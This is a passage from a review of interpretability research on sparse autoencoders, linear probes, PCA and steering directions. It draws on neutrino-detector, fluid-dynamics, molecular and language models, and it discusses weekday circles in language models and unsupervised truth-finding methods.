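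If all the latents in one layer are unselective for a concept, the network may still have a selective direction for it in another layer. In the last layer, the best latent for an event's depth in the detector had an AUROC of only 0.60, but an SAE trained on the second layer had one with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.984 after matching.

### The same latents in two tasks

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also tested whether the network used the latents they had named. PolarBERT's direction head, which turns the final vector into a predicted direction, barely depended on them. Setting the clean latent to zero increased the error by 0.03°, about the same as removing unrelated latents that fired equally often (0.02°). Removing 194 latents whose activity fell as events got noisier had no effect.

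By contrast, setting the brightness latent that had failed the selectivity tests to zero increased the error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. But raising it also increased the error, so the head doesn't seem to treat a higher value as "brighter". Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues think this latent keeps the vector within its normal range. Its large effect therefore doesn't explain how the network computes a direction.

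They then used gradients to find the axis of activation space to which the direction head was most sensitive. That axis accounted for 98% of the sensitivity across all events combined, but it didn't match any concept they had named. It accounted for none of the sensitivity for the median event, so it mainly describes a minority of events on which the head is very sensitive.

A second head, trained on the same vector to predict the size of the direction error, gave different results. Removing the clean latent multiplied the predicted error plus one degree by about 1.36, while removing the 194 latents multiplied it by about 2.2. Most of the 194 had failed as detectors of clean events, but they share a simple description, "less active on noisier events", and together they had a larger effect than the best single latent. A single description can therefore sometimes cover a concept that takes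 many latents.

The second head was also useful for selecting events. Without selection, the median direction error was 51.3°. Keeping only the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error reduced it to 3.15°, compared with 20.2° for keeping the 20% with the highest charge. A linear regression on the raw vector achieved 3.16°, so the accuracy doesn't depend on the SAE. The SAE's contribution was evidence that the head relies on how clean and bright an event is, though the researchers point out that physicists would expect this anyway. Removing PC10, which tracks the same properties, might have revealed the same dependence.

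### Thousands of latents that correlate with one quantity

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) applied an SAE to Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. The SAE mapped a vector of 2,816 activations from the middle layer to 22,528 latents. They studied simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form vortices.

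To find latents related to the physics, the researchers compared each latent's activation with enstrophy, the squared local rotation of the fluid summed over the whole flow. They added up each latent's activation over the picture at every time step and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and enstrophy. The best latent reached 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values, 99% of correlations were below 0.30. But with the real values, 10% of the latents exceeded 0.30 according to the text, or 6% according to a figure, which is at least 1,300 latents.

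Many of these latents may track only time. Without an external force, enstrophy in a two-dimensional flow can only fall, so any latent that decreased steadily over the simulation would correlate almost perfectly with enstrophy. Shuffling the time steps removes this trend from the comparison, so the threshold is too easy to pass.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mapped where the top latents were active. At an early time step, some latents were active in the same kind of region in two simulations; one, for example, was active in the vertical bands between layers of fluid in both. This similarity disappeared at later steps, and the latents didn't correspond consistently to any familiar physical quantity. They can't tell whether this reflects Walrus itself or their choice of layer and SAE.

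It is unclear whether the SAE gave any gain here, because the study doesn't compare it with PCA or the raw activations. Each of the 2,816 raw activations could also have been ranked by enstrophy and drawn as a map. The result is consistent with the no-gain argument, but also with the SAE decomposing the activations well and the ranking choosing the wrong latents.

### Readable, prominent and steerable

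Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, studied smaller networks that process pictures of a two-dimensional flow. The study separates three properties that a quantity can have in a network:

- It is *decodable* if a linear probe can predict it from the activation vector.
- It is *prominent* if it dominates the main directions found without labels.
- It is *steerable* if moving the vector along a direction changes that quantity in the output without disrupting anything else.

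Modgil fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before opening the test data, and removed the effect of elapsed time before scoring probes for enstrophy. To measure prominence, he used PCA to reduce the 128-dimensional activation vector to 32 components. He then found the three directions that varied least within simulations relative to how much they varied between simulations, and recorded the strongest correlation any of them had with enstrophy.

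| Network | Decodability (R²) | Prominence (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Predicts its own features of a later picture | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Same, but trained on unphysical motion | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Matches shifted, rotated or reflected copies of one picture | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Predicts the velocities in a later picture | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Probes recovered enstrophy best from networks whose unsupervised directions barely tracked it. The data did not support the first hypothesis, that predicting features of a real flow would organise a network around physical quantities. A network trained on unphysical motion and one given no motion at all both did about as well as the network trained on real flow, or better.

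A second study suggested that the training objective determines whether enstrophy is prominent. In networks trained only to reproduce the velocities in the current picture, enstrophy had a prominence of 0.86. Modgil added a regulariser that keeps each entry of the activation vector varying and discourages correlations between entries. Prominence fell to 0.52, while decodability rose from 0.86 to 0.93. In networks that reproduced vorticity (local rotation) instead, prominence fell by 0.15, less than the drop of 0.20 required in advance, so the hypothesis was only partly supported. The regulariser also made the reproduced pictures about 25 times less accurate, which could explain some of the drop.

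A network may represent a concept well even if its main unsupervised directions do not track it. For someone already interested in enstrophy, the unsupervised directions were no better than a linear probe. Where enstrophy was prominent, though, someone who wasn't looking for it could have discovered it through them.

Prominent or decodable directions did not necessarily control anything. In exploratory tests on 21 networks, Modgil moved the activation vector along 84 principal directions. None changed the output's energy and spectral shape by as much as a combined 0.1 log units (about 10%) per standard deviation. Spectral shape is how the energy is divided between large and small swirls. A supervised direction predicted spectral shape with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving along that direction barely changed the output. The correlation was 0.96 even in an untrained network.

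Modgil then built networks in which information about overall energy could reach the output only through a code of eight numbers. He also degraded the information about spectral shape on the other route. Energy and shape had a correlation of −0.82 in the data, so PCA on this code returned mixtures of the two. He used a different method to find the direction whose effect on the output was closest to making the whole flow stronger or weaker. In one early design, this rescaling explained all but about 4% of the direction's effect, while it left 31% to 59% of the first principal component's effect unexplained.

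On new data, the final design had a working direction for energy in all five main networks and for shape in three, one short of the pass mark. So choosing directions by their effects, without labels, can separate concepts that PCA merges. But this required changing the networks, and Modgil does not claim that the results extend to larger models or other data.

### Molecules and proteins

Sometimes a few of a network's raw coordinates contain most of its information about a concept. In *BARTSmiles*, Chilingaryan, Tamoyan and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 1.7 billion molecules written as text. They averaged its final outputs over each molecule to get 1,024 raw coordinates. On one task from ClinTox, a toxicity dataset, a single coordinate had an AUROC of 0.77 and a linear combination of seven had 0.987, compared with 0.997 for fine-tuning the whole network.

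A decomposition could hardly have predicted better than those seven coordinates, though it might have made them easier to name. Chilingaryan and colleagues caution that the result may hold only for their validation data. Under some settings, the probe also selected the same coordinates for both ClinTox tasks, so they may not be selective for either.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cite work by Simon and Zou and by Gujral and others that used SAEs to find interpretable latents in protein language models. The molecular result shows why such studies need to count how many raw neurons pass the same tests as the latents.

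### A concept that fills a plane

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. This is a counterexample to the no-gain argument's assumption that a concept should have a direction of its own.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one. The table gives each day's coordinates on two perpendicular axes and the horizontal coordinate of the day two days later.

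| Day | Horizontal | Vertical | Horizontal, two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.90 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 0.62 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.62 |

Wednesday and Saturday have the same horizontal coordinate, so that coordinate alone isn't enough to work out the day two days later. Both coordinates together are enough, because adding two days rotates every point by about 103 degrees. The new horizontal coordinate is −0.22 times the old horizontal one minus 0.97 times the old vertical one. Tilting an axis slightly would give every day a different value, but no single axis can preserve the weekly cycle, because a line that kept the days in order would put two consecutive days at opposite ends.

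Engels and colleagues call a concept reducible if some rotation splits it into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or if it splits into parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible, meaning that it needs several dimensions. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a concept comes. One measure is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a line can pass through at most two of them, or 29%.

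Their method for finding such concepts starts from an ordinary SAE:

1. Group latents that write similar directions.
2. Reconstruct each activation using only the latents in one group.
3. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and check for irreducible shapes, either by eye or with the numerical measures.

An SAE could represent the circle with a few latents that are often active together, but the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a small part of it. A latent might then be selective for Monday, but the order of the days would be visible only from the whole group. Engels and colleagues also found circles for months in both models and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They conclude from interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months.

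Someone already interested in weekdays can see the circle without an SAE. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found it in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging each day's activations over a set of template sentences. In another set of sentences, which combined days with clock times, ordinary PCA placed the days in the plane of the second and third components. The SAE's advantage was that it could find the circle without anyone choosing to look at weekdays.

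We can see the circle without knowing what the points between the days mean. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning a time of day shifts a weekday's position towards the previous or next day, and concluded that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts with explicit clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

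Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, so the circle behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. Seven selective latents, one per day, might therefore describe this layer fairly well, but they would leave out the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and others, who found that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations. Researchers who find such a shape therefore need to test what the points between the known values mean and whether the model uses them.

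### Looking for truth without labels

Another method searches for one useful direction instead of decomposing the whole space. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which aims to find a direction that shows whether a statement is true. It adds the answers "Yes" and "No" to each question and records the activations for both versions. A linear function followed by a squashing function then turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimises the average of

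(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second prevents the method from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Nobody has to label which answers are correct, so the method might work on questions that people can't answer.

But many other properties meet these conditions equally well. Suppose that p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0 for every question about sport, and that the values are reversed for every other question. Both terms are then zero, although the probabilities depend only on the topic. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such solutions exist for arbitrary properties. A linear direction can reach one only if the layer represents the right combination of topic and answer, so the proof alone doesn't show that this happens in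 practice.

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments and found settings where unsupervised methods predicted a different prominent property instead of the model's knowledge. They conclude that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. They also suspect that future methods will struggle to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Modgil's results give another reason not to rely on prominence, because changing the training objective made enstrophy much less prominent but easier to decode. A direction from contrast-consistent search could improve on raw coordinates, since it combines all of them into one readable number. But people need questions with known answers to check that the number measures truth, and they could use the same questions to train an ordinary probe. The method's distinctive value would be on questions without known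 answers, where people can't run this check.

### Latents as a source of hypotheses

A latent doesn't have to be very selective to suggest a concept that nobody had listed, because researchers can test the suggestion separately. For example, Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering latents, and Gupta and colleagues could then study it using only average activations and interventions.

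Many hypotheses suggested by latents fail when tested. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues looked for latents in PolarBERT whose activity varied with the direction of an event, without first choosing a concept to test. Of the 91 latents active enough to analyse, 61 varied with horizontal direction, and most of these were most active for one broad range of directions. None showed the sixfold pattern that IceCube's hexagonal layout would produce. The researchers think the variation probably came from an uneven distribution of events in the sample. Another 207 latents rose or fell steadily with the vertical angle, but none passed the matched tests.

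With thousands of latents, people also need a way to choose which ones to examine. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked theirs by correlation with enstrophy, which makes the search manageable but favours latents related to something physicists already measure. A simpler method can also lead to the same discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find a flaw in a dataset, and logistic regression revealed the same flaw.
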